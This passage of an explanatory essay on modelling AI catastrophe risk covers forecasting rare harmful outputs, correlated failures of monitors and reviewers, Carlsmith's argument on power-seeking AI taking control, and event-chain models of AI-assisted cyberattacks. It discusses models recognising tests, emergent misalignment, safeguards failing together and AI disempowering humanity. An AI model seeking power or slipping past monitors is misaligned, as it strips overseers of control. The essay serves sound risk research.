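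Measurements of evaluation awareness may also fail to transfer between models. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that questions chosen because they drew out one model's awareness could do little better than chance on another. Which model wrote the real-use transcripts also accounted for 11% of the variation in scores. Every model that judged the transcripts found Claude's less like tests.

Developers could avoid some of this by testing with prompts that resemble real use. OpenAI does so to estimate how common a behaviour will be, a method it calls deployment simulation. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), the method loses resolution for sufficiently rare behaviours, and most behaviours that matter for a catastrophe would have to be rare.

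### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues deals with rarity. It begins with the elicitation probability of each query, *p*, which is the share of a model's responses to that query that show the bad behaviour. Most queries have a tiny *p*, and much of the danger comes from the few with the largest. Jones and colleagues convert *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. They write *Q*(*n*) for the score that one query in *n* exceeds. The statistics of extreme values suggest that for the highest scores

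$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b$$

where *a* and *b* are constants and *a* is negative. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to numbers of queries that they have not tried.

The line means that when each probability is written as a power of ten, the size of the worst query's exponent shrinks by the same factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a *p* above 10⁻³ and one in 1,000 has a *p* above 10⁻². The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2. At 10,000 queries it should shrink by another third, to 1.33, which makes the worst query's probability about 5%. At 100,000 queries, a hundred times the size of the test, the forecast exponent is 0.89 and the probability about 13%, although no query in the test had a probability above 1% or so.

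Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, with another model writing 100,000 queries for each. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% came that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. To save computing time, most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, not of any useful answer.

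Even with an error of a factor of ten, the estimate compares well with the other inputs to a catastrophe model, most of which nobody has measured. The method is probably the best example of a small AI experiment that yields a number for large-scale use. However, it assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, that attackers do not adjust their queries to the model, and that the test set is large enough to show the shape of the extreme tail.

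Schwarzer (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real user prompts that had been marked as toxic, where the last assumption matters a great deal. For all eleven language models, the method underestimated the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. Schwarzer shows that the forecast can be far too low when the test set lacks a rare kind of input that occurs in real use, because the ten highest test scores carry no information about inputs of that kind.

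### Safeguards that fail together

A modeller who had reliable rates for several mechanisms would also need to know how those rates depend on one another. A model with *n* parameters has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to consider, so five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45. Specialists at a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues saw this as a good reason to keep risk models small. Most current models assume that the parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues call "rarely justified". For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

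Suppose a company relies on three safeguards: training that makes an agent refuse harmful tasks, an automatic monitor, and a human reviewer. Each fails in 10% of cases. If the failures are independent, all three fail in 0.1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that a shared cause, such as an unfamiliar type of task that none of the safeguards was designed for, is present in a tenth of cases. When it is present, each safeguard fails 73% of the time, and otherwise each fails 3% of the time. The overall failure rate of each is still 0.1 × 0.73 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 10%. But the chance that all three fail is

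$$0.1 \times 0.73^3 + 0.9 \times 0.03^3 \approx 0.039$$

or 3.9%, which is 39 times the figure for independent safeguards.

Testing each of the three safeguards separately would give the same results with or without the shared cause. If a modeller knows only that each fails 10% of the time, the chance that all three fail could be anything from zero to 10%. Testing them together on 1,000 cases would be enough to tell the difference, because all three would fail in about 39 cases with the shared cause and about one without it. But the shared cause would have to occur as often in the test as in real use, which raises the problem of transfer again.

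The dependence between failures also changes which remedy looks best. A fourth safeguard with the same failure rates would cut the chance of total failure tenfold if failures were independent, but only from 3.9% to 2.8% if they share a cause. Making the shared cause half as common instead would cut the chance from 3.9% to 1.9%. A model that assumed independence could not represent that option.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the same reasoning to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. It compares seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique may fail to provide safety. If every technique had the same failure modes, using several at once would add no protection. The comparison relies on analysis rather than measurement, so it can identify which techniques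 are likely to fail together, but it does not supply the 73% or the 3%.

### Developers, attackers and models all respond

The ozone forecasts changed because chemists corrected their measurements, while the reactions stayed the same. In AI, publishing a measurement can change the thing it measured. Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping training early avoided emergent misalignment in five of the seven cases where it had appeared on their general tests, while losing at most a tenth of what the model had learned about the task. If developers start stopping training early, the rates in the same paper will overstate how often emergent misalignment occurs afterwards. Schwarzer proposes that developers fine-tune a model to make the forecast of its rare failures more accurate, which would make the forecast a target of training.

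Attackers also adapt to what works, whereas the method assumes that people send their queries independently of one another. In the example above, the worst of 100,000 queries succeeds about 13% of the time. An attacker who found that query and sent it 20 times would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, and could then share the query with others.

Jackson and colleagues write that most current risk models describe one likely attack against one assumed set of defences at a single point in time. But defenders patch their systems and attackers change tactics, sometimes within a single attack that lasts for weeks. The workshop participants also expected that as AI becomes part of ordinary criminal work, fewer attacks will be carried out without it, and researchers will lose the historical baseline they use to estimate how much AI adds.

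Modellers can represent such responses. Jackson and colleagues say it is technically feasible to give variables a date, add a function for how defenders respond, or connect attack and defence in a loop. But each addition brings new parameters to estimate, and the researchers expect the uncertainty to grow substantially. The ozone models also included feedback, such as the air cooling as its composition changed, but physicists already knew the laws that governed it. Nobody has a comparable law for how quickly companies fix a fault or how often criminals share a successful prompt.

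### No conserved quantity and no complete list

Chemical reactions move atoms between compounds without creating or destroying any. Each chlorine atom that leaves ClO ends up in HCl, chlorine nitrate or some other compound, so modellers could check for errors by adding up the chlorine in all its forms and comparing the total with what CFCs had delivered. A wrong rate constant could put chlorine in the wrong compound, but it could not produce more chlorine than people had released, which limited the effect of any one error.

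Misaligned behaviour does not obey any such rule. Developers can copy a model, along with its flaws, at almost no cost, and a fault they train out of one model need not reappear in another. If monitors catch 99 attempts in a year, researchers have no known total to subtract from, so they cannot work out whether there were 100 attempts or 1,000. Computing power comes closest to a conserved quantity, because chips and electricity limit the number of agent runs, but this constrains only one of the four factors in the formula for λ. *Dark Speculation* (2025) makes a related comparison with climate science, where agreed observables such as temperature and sea level support probabilistic models of the whole system. It cites the view that machine learning research has no agreed standard for quantifying properties like catastrophic risk.

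Researchers also have no complete list of the things that could go wrong. Engineers who estimate the risk of a nuclear accident assume that they can identify in advance the ways a reactor might fail, and Jackson and colleagues argue that this assumption does not hold for general-purpose AI systems in open-ended environments. Some workshop participants think many current methods give a lower bound on the total risk, because they cover only the scenarios that someone has chosen to model. Even in cybersecurity, which has detailed catalogues of attack methods, the coverage is partial, and nobody has an objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough. Emergent misalignment was not on researchers' lists until Betley and colleagues found it by accident. The ozone modellers worked with a far smaller set of possible causes and still missed the one that produced the Antarctic hole.

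### Too little work or the wrong kind of system

One explanation is that the field is young and small. The workshop participants described both AI risk modelling and AI evaluation as under-resourced. Much of the agenda that Jackson and colleagues drew up afterwards is ordinary work that researchers could start now, such as creating common formats for reporting test results and running trials that check one part of a risk model. Such a trial might measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers and compare the result with the figure assumed in the risk model.

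Recent work on emergent misalignment supports this explanation by showing that an effect that looked arbitrary is partly predictable. Before fine-tuning models on harmful examples, Li, Dai and colleagues measured how close each of 822 test prompts lay to those examples in the model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts tended to produce more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. This figure is somewhat inflated because they averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the network layer with the best correlation. Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions from similar internal signals and accounted for 20 to 50% of the variation. Both results suggest that the differences between experiments follow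 rules that researchers can find, though neither provides a rate constant.

The other explanation is that AI and the society around it cannot be modelled this way at all. Touzet and colleagues note that developers of complex conventional software, such as a search engine, can explain what each component does and trace why the software returned a particular result. Developers grow AI models from data and computing power and cannot do the same, so Touzet and colleagues expect knowledge of AI to remain incomplete for as long as developers build it like this. They still think modelling particular scenarios can reduce the uncertainty.

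Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, sort the field's problems by type, which helps to separate the two explanations. Some problems lack scientific consensus, some arise because AI practice conflicts with established risk management methods, and some remain because people agree on what to do but have not done it. Only the last type is plainly a shortage of effort. They also caution that some of their open problems may never be solved and will need constant management.

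Supporters of trying to build a model can reply that the ozone models were also incomplete but still useful. The United States banned CFCs in aerosols while the official estimate was still changing, and chemists learned from the models which reactions to measure again. Jackson and colleagues make a similar case for AI. Two risk models might give very different estimates of the expected damage and still rank the same precaution as the most effective at reducing it, which may be enough to make a decision.

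The reply answers the demand for completeness well, but not the problems of transfer and dependence. The rate constants in the ozone models remained valid when scientists added the cloud reactions, but the numbers in a model of AI risk may not hold for the next generation of AI systems. Agreement between models on the best precaution is also less reassuring if they all assume that safeguards fail independently, as most now do, because they would all rank a fourth safeguard too highly.

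The two explanations probably apply to different parts of the problem. More work could plausibly solve much of the transfer and dependence problem for a fixed system over a short period, by testing safeguards together, using prompts closer to real use, and finding rules that predict how a change in training changes behaviour. A good test of such a rule, for example the link between a model's size and emergent misalignment, would be to predict the rates in the next generation of models before anyone measures them. The responses of attackers, companies and governments are harder to predict, because better measurements of AI systems do not reveal what people will do. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty because people change their habits during an outbreak, and Jackson and colleagues recommend the epidemiologists' practice of running several models and weighting each by its predictive skill.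 But epidemiologists can work out those weights by comparing past forecasts with what happened, which is not yet possible for AI catastrophes because none has occurred.

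## Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises

An analyst who cannot simulate the whole system can still write down an argument for why a catastrophe would happen, estimate the probability of each premise, and multiply the estimates. This method needs no rate constants and always produces a number. Joseph Carlsmith produced the best-known example at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk.

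### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power because it helps them reach objectives their developers did not intend, and humanity permanently loses control to them by 2070. The argument concerns systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, which Carlsmith calls APS systems. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve.

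| Premise, to come true by 2070 | Probability, given the premises above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do serious harm, say over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
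| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. He calls the numbers subjective and unstable, and offers them mainly so that people can disagree with him productively. In May 2022 he added a note putting the total above 10%, without new figures for the separate premises. Faster AI progress alone cannot explain the change, because even if premise 1 were certain, the other five would give only 7.9%. He must also have raised the probability of a later premise or given more weight to scenarios outside the six.

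Raising each of the first five figures by ten points gives a total of 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.8%. Few people can reliably tell a 40% hunch from a 50% one, so people who nearly agree on every premise can still reach totals that differ about sixfold. Carlsmith's low and high estimates gave totals of about 1% and 40%, and his central figure moved between 1 and 10% with his mood. A ten-point change also matters more when the starting figure is low. Moving premise 3 from 40 to 50% raises the total by a quarter, while moving premise 2 from 80 to 90% raises it by an eighth.

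### Probabilities that depend on the earlier steps

Multiplication is valid here because of the chain rule of probability:

$$P(A_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } A_n) = P(A_1)\times P(A_2 \mid A_1)\times \dots \times P(A_n \mid A_1, \dots, A_{n-1})$$

The vertical bar means "given", so each factor must be the probability of a premise assuming all the earlier premises are true. On Carlsmith's figures, the probability that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070 is 5.4%, which already includes the uncertainty about premises 1 to 4. An analyst who put this 5.4% in the fifth row in place of 40% would count the uncertainty twice and get a total of 0.7%.

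People usually make the mistake more subtly, by failing to imagine how much they would have learned by the time the earlier premises came true. Before the 2016 US presidential election, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him about a 50% chance at each, or less than 2% overall. Trump passed the first four. By Silver's numbers he then had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Arbital's online article *Multiple stage fallacy* allows that a low initial estimate may have been reasonable. The mistake was to keep the last two stages at 50%, because a candidate who had passed the first four was probably stronger than Silver had thought.

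### How the number of steps affects the answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, uses Silver's forecast to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. He traces the error to three habits: estimating each stage's probability without assuming that the earlier stages have happened, overlooking other ways to reach the outcome, and choosing probabilities near the middle of the range. A motivated sceptic can exploit the last habit by adding stages to lower the result.

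Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the criticism to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argued that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Six steps give 1.6% and three give 12.5%, so Carlsmith's 5% is about what the format alone would produce.

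Splitting a premise should make no difference if the estimates are consistent. Premise 5, at 40%, could become two steps of about 63% each. But an analyst who didn't know that the steps should multiply to 40% might cautiously give each one 50%, and the total would drop from 5.1% to 3.2% although nothing about the world had changed. Wording can have the same effect. Soares thinks that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so premise 5 should be very likely if premise 4 is true. Carlsmith was sympathetic to this point and had been considering revising premise 5 to reflect it.

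Carlsmith tested for the problem by cutting his argument to three premises. He gave 65% to APS systems becoming feasible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to the unsafe ones then causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, so halving the number of steps did not raise his estimate as the fallacy would predict. He doubted that the test proved much, since he was used to thinking in terms of six premises. The two versions are also slightly inconsistent, because every scenario that satisfies the six premises also satisfies the three, so the short version should be at least as likely, yet its product is lower. The gap is within the noise he admits to, but it suggests that he may have been adjusting the factors to fit a total he had in mind as much as calculating the total from them.

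Soares got 77% from the three-premise version and 69% from the six, which he took as a sign that he too had been affected. He considered both figures too low. Setting his six estimates beside Carlsmith's shows where they disagree:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares ÷ Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 1.25 |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 40% | 90% | 2.25 |
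| 4. Serious harm | 65% | 95% | 1.5 |
| 5. Permanent loss of power | 40% | 95% | 2.4 |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 1.05 |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **69%** | **13** |

Using Soares's figures for premises 3 and 5 alone would raise Carlsmith's total to 27%. Two people who gave only their totals, 5% and 69%, would have little to discuss. Splitting up the argument lets them concentrate on how hard it is to build safe systems and whether a large disaster would become a total one.

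Carlsmith answers the general criticism by pointing out that some outcomes do require many things to happen. For example, nobody should estimate in a single step the probability of being struck by lightning during a shark attack just after winning the lottery. Squeezing an argument into few premises can hide how much it requires. Where one underlying factor drives several steps, he recommends making that factor a premise. Silver might have asked how likely it was that Trump was a very effective campaigner, and then how likely he was to win if so. Yudkowsky had singled out Kaufman's breakdown of the odds that cryonics will work as an egregious case of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) also accepts that people can misuse the method.

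The chain rule is a theorem, so the error comes from how people choose their estimates. It is hard to know in advance whether that error makes the result too high or too low. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) studied a related argument built from layers of protection and found that, for someone with no evidence either way, the relationships between the layers make doom more likely than it might first appear. This supports Soares's distrust of even odds at every step but doesn't provide better ones.

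### Many routes to the same outcome

A chain of premises measures one route. If several routes lead to disaster, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)\cdots(1 - p_m)$$

when the routes are independent. Four independent routes of 5% each give 18.5%. Soares presses this objection against Carlsmith, who concedes that his figure is a lower bound. Developers could deploy a dangerous system by accident, even if it did not look attractive. They could build one out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. Systems that fall short of his definition of APS could also seek power.

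Carlsmith doubts that these gaps matter much, because nearly every story of AI taking power includes enormous damage and then a complete loss of human control, so premises 4 to 6 exclude little. He did not think that scenarios outside his premises made up close to half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If they did make up half, his original estimate would double to about 10%, still far from Soares's figure. Most of the difference between the two men's figures therefore comes from their estimates for each step.

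Listing routes to catastrophe can also inflate the total. Ten independent routes at 10% each give a 65% chance that at least one occurs, so an analyst who considers 10% a modest figure for anything could reach 65% by thinking of ten stories. Soares's more telling point is that the result depends on which outcome gets the long list of conditions. He invented an argument in which humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers approach alignment seriously and competently. Someone trying to be reasonably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. Multiplying them gives a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe.

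Carlsmith had also restated his argument in terms of survival, but only by negating each premise, so that any one of six things would save humanity and the answer was bound to be about 95%. In Soares's version, survival requires three things at once. If an analyst wrote both kinds of argument independently and the chances of catastrophe and survival did not add up to 100%, the analyst would know that at least one list contained an unnecessary condition. In Soares's example, the obvious candidate is the 20 years, since ten might be enough if alignment were easy enough.

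Carlsmith deliberately leaves out other routes that do not involve power-seeking AI. Sienicki and Sienicki think that multiplying factors such as capability, autonomy and access for every kind of AI catastrophe would hide important differences between the causes. They sketch two sequences. In one, a hazard has serious effects, spreads, escapes intervention and becomes a civilisation-scale catastrophe, after which efforts to preserve or rebuild society fail. In the other, people gradually and permanently hand decisions over to AI.

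The handover could happen while AI systems did exactly what their users asked, so its chain should not require a trillion dollars of damage. Even the sequence for disasters is only a guide, because some steps may happen together and a permanent loss may occur during the catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability for either sequence. They want separate evidence for each transition and warn that evidence for one transition does not support the whole chain.

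### Replacing each number with a range

Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 doesn't show how unsure he is about it. An analyst can replace each figure with a range and use Monte Carlo simulation, as the ozone modellers did with rate constants. If the factors are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so ranges that average to the original figures leave the overall probability unchanged. But they change the distribution of the results. Suppose an argument has three independent steps, each equally likely to have a true probability of 20% or 80%. The average product is 12.5%, the same as for three steps of 50%, but the product is 3.2% or less in half of the cases and 51% in one case in eight. One low factor makes the product low, because no other factor can rise above 100% to make up for it.

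*Dissolving AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) applied this idea to a survey of 42 people from online forums that discuss AI risk. Bates, a health economist, adapted Carlsmith's steps, leaving out the 2070 deadline and asking what would follow once someone had built AI with general human-level abilities. He picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. The products averaged about 9.6%, but roughly half were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher. He concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk of an out-of-control AI is low, and gave 1.6% as his headline figure.

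The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, which gives very low results much more influence than an ordinary average does. Commenters objected that this figure is not the chance of a catastrophe. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, the chance of catastrophe is the ordinary average, 25.5%, whereas the geometric mean of odds gives about 9%. Bates replied that there were good, though not decisive, reasons to summarise this kind of data with a geometric mean, and that his main point was about the spread. The ordinary average is the right one if the survey numbers represent a set of possible worlds, but it may not be if they are opinions to pool.

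Another objection concerns the random mixing of people's answers. One commenter imagined an optimist who gives 10% to each of six steps and a pessimist who gives 99%. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Choosing between their answers at random for every step gives an average of only 2.6%, because almost every mixture contains several of the optimist's answers. If people tend to be optimistic or pessimistic about every step, the method combines their answers into sets of views that nobody holds.

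Bates checked by multiplying each respondent's own answers together, which gave an average of 17.3%. Mixing different respondents' answers had therefore cut the average by almost half. He considered an error of that size tolerable when the estimates themselves differed by factors of ten or more. That may be fair for his claim that many of the possible risks are low, but not for the headline figure. The analysis was more useful for finding where respondents disagreed. Those who called themselves experts put the chance that people would fail to contain a misbehaving AI at about three in four, while the others put it at about one in two. The two groups differed much less on every other step.

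### From a chain to a network

A Bayesian network can show that one premise affects several others or that a step is optional, which a chain cannot. It is a diagram of variables joined by one-way arrows, with a table giving the probability of each variable for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. For example, Carlsmith's two versions together imply a chance of about 15% that safe systems are much harder to build even if there are no strong incentives to build APS systems. The six-step chain omits this branch. Including it in a network raises the total from 5.1% to 5.6%, if the later steps are equally likely on both branches.

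The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project tried to draw such a diagram for the whole debate. It grew out of Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's 2019 map of disagreements about AI alignment. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the work, which began with a year of funding through the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The team built its map in Analytica, a commercial program for decision models. In the map, hypotheses about such things as computer hardware, brain science and competition between developers feed into how soon high-level machine intelligence might arrive, how quickly it might improve, and whether safety research succeeds.

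The map ends in two kinds of outcome. In the first, a misaligned system or a coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome all opposition. In the second, people gradually lose control to many systems, a sudden shock causes automated systems to fail together, or competition destroys much of what people value. The team models these as points of no return and does not model the catastrophe itself.

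Some parts of the map already describe a calculation. For example, a project could gain a decisive advantage by outgrowing the rest of the world economy. Suppose it starts with 1% of world output and doubles in size relative to everyone else every six months. It would pass half of world output after about 6.6 doublings, or 3.3 years, and would succeed if its lead over rivals lasted longer than that. The starting share and growth rate are invented, and finding credible values for them was the unfinished part of the mapping project.

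The team planned to collect probabilities from experts, fill in the map and run Monte Carlo simulations on it. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the team's summary report, says that by June 2022 an initial version of the software could accept such estimates. Filling in the map would take many of them, because a yes-or-no variable that depends on five others needs 32 probabilities, most of them for combinations of circumstances nobody has seen. The team also acknowledged that its treatment of gradual loss of control was too black and white and ignored possible recovery from a temporary loss.

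Language models might do some of this work. Meyer's (2025) thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, describes AMTAIR, a system that uses them to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks. The model first extracts the claims and the connections between them, then adds the probabilities. Meyer reports that the system extracted Carlsmith's argument and did in minutes what would take a person weeks. He hopes to use it to compare different authors' views, test how a policy would change their conclusions, and update the networks from prediction markets. He describes the extraction as imperfect and its validation as preliminary.

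Faster extraction would make it easier to compare authors, because it could put dozens of arguments into the same form. But it would not make the probabilities more accurate. A network that a language model copied perfectly from Carlsmith's report would still contain his 40% for premise 3, whether or not that estimate is right.

### Time, feedback and evidence

Neither a chain of premises nor an ordinary Bayesian network includes the timing of events. Carlsmith's 5% would be the same whether all the danger fell in the 2030s or in the 2060s, although the two cases call for very different precautions. The arrows in a Bayesian network also cannot form a loop, so the network can represent an accident leading to stricter rules that make the next accident less likely only if the modeller draws a separate copy of the variables for each period.

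Carlsmith and Soares disagree about such a loop. Carlsmith gives premise 4 only 65%, partly because he expects smaller failures to come first and prompt people to act. Soares expects governments to waste any warning, as he believes they did after the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith replied that an AI attack that killed 50 million people could lead to research bans and threats of war against countries that kept building. They disagree about how a society would respond over several years, but the method requires each of them to give the answer as a single percentage.

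The percentages are also only loosely connected to experiments. Emergent misalignment, for example, seems relevant to premise 3, since it shows that narrow training can produce broad misbehaviour. If an analyst judged that finding twice as likely in a world where premise 3 is true as in one where it is false, Bayes' rule would raise the premise's probability from 40% to 57% and Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 7.3%. But the factor of two would be another judgement, because nobody has run the experiment in both kinds of world.

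## Event-chain models built from test results and expert estimates

Carlsmith had to judge each premise directly because nobody has records of people losing power to AI systems. Engineers estimate the risk of a rare accident by breaking it into smaller steps, some of which happen often enough to count. They arrange the steps in an event chain, an ordered list from a first event to a harm, with a probability for each step. Researchers have built event chains for cyberattacks in which criminals or spies use AI, using test scores and expert estimates where an engineer would use failure records.

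### Pumps, leaks and reactor cores

The *Reactor Safety Study*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, inspired this work. Reactors had not run long enough for anyone to estimate the rate of meltdowns by counting them, so a team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, analysed two plants in detail and used them to represent about a hundred. Jackson and colleagues describe the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

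An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a leak in a cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system, which either works or fails. Every path ends in a safe shutdown or some degree of damage. A fault tree works backward from one failure to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. It joins these causes with AND gates, which require every cause below them, and OR gates, which require only one.

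Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe leaks once in 1,000 years of operation and the reactor then needs emergency cooling. The cooling fails if both of its pumps fail or if it loses power. If each pump fails 3% of the time, independently of the other, both fail 0.09% of the time. Adding a 0.1% chance of losing power gives about a 0.19% chance that the cooling fails. This kind of leak therefore leads to a melted core about once in 530,000 years. The analyst repeats the calculation for every other initial fault and adds up the frequencies.

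The study estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or roughly one melt every 200 years across 100 reactors. In 1978 a review group appointed by the Commission and led by the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. Some of the data were thin, some of the statistics were wrong, and the analysts had not dealt adequately with failures that share a cause. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low.

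The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979. Two months later, a stuck valve and a series of operator errors partly melted a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study's ranking of dangers proved more useful than its estimate of total risk, because it had rated small leaks and human error as more important than the large pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on.

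Analysts could build these trees because they had the plant's drawings. They could list every pump, valve and cable, and they knew from physics that a core without cooling melts. They could also learn from failure records at other plants with the same type of pump. AI developers have no such drawings for a language model, and Jackson and colleagues add that its errors can look like correct answers. An analyst therefore cannot list the parts of the model that might fail. The AI researchers instead put most of the chain outside the model, in the steps an attacker must complete to get past a target's defences.

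### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published its version of the method in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies them to cyberattacks.

The modeller first chooses scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. SaferAI took its attackers from the research institute RAND's scale, which runs from amateur hackers (OC1) to the most capable state agencies (OC5). The categories in the methodology paper can be combined in 560 ways. The researchers cut these to nine by favouring attacks that had been common and dropping those that were unrealistic, near-duplicates, or unlikely to benefit from AI.

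Each scenario then becomes a product of four factors:

$$R = A \times n \times p \times D$$

Here *R* is the expected harm in dollars per year, *A* the number of attackers, *n* the number of attempts each makes per year, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *D* the damage from each success. Multiplying *A* by *n* gives the frequency of the first event. The probability *p* is the product of the probabilities of completing each step of the attack, given that the previous step succeeded. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics.

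Murray and colleagues discuss how finely to divide the steps. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test. But a model that spells out the methods of getting into a network will miss some, while an expert asked whether a state agency could get in will allow for unlisted methods. Experts may also picture different methods for the same small step, so that their combined answers don't describe any attack that could really happen.

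The third step is to estimate the baseline, which is the harm attackers would do without AI. SaferAI drew its baseline from police and government reports, security companies and past cases, and a specialist reviewed each model. To test whether reviewers would catch mistakes, the researchers gave one of them twelve probabilities, three of them falsified, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer.

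Next, the modeller picks test scores that could indicate how much AI changes each factor. SaferAI used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and matched each factor to one of them. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that a model must find, exploit or repair.

In the fifth step, experts look at a task from the benchmark and suppose that it is the hardest one an AI system can do. They estimate what the factor would be if attackers had that system, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They then discuss their answers and estimate again. The change from the baseline is the uplift from AI.

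Finally, the modeller fits a probability distribution to each estimate and combines the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation. Each run takes every factor from the same expert, which avoids mixing optimists' and pessimists' answers, the practice Bates's commenters objected to.

### One chain from gangs to dollars

SaferAI published one baseline in full. It concerns ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In the scenario, gangs of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal and lock their data, and demand money for both.

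| Factor | Low (5th percentile) | Best guess | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | | 6.4% | |
| Average ransom paid per success | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Victim's recovery cost per success | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

In the model, ten gangs make 200 attempts each per year, and 128 of the 2,000 attempts succeed. Each successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million on average, for a total of $102 million a year. The average ransom per victim is low because the researchers assumed that 30% of victims pay, at $550,000 each. Recovery costs make up about four-fifths of the damage.

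The number of gangs is itself calculated from a chain of estimates. Murray and colleagues assumed that about 700 groups rent ransomware from its makers and that 200 of them match the size and skill in the scenario. They estimated that 40% of these attack companies of the right size, 40% of those both steal and lock data, and 29% of those break in by the route the scenario assumes. That leaves nine, which they rounded to ten. The 40% for stealing and locking data came from one of several conflicting sources. Others found data theft, one of the two elements, in 83% or 96% of ransomware cases. Using 80% instead of 40% would have doubled the number of gangs.

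The 6.4% chance of success is just as sensitive because it combines nine uncertain steps, with an average chance of about 74% per step. If every step were five percentage points more likely to succeed, the overall chance would rise to about 11.6% and the total harm would nearly double.

Using ranges instead of best guesses also changes the answer. SaferAI describes quantities such as the number of gangs with a distribution whose mean is

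$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

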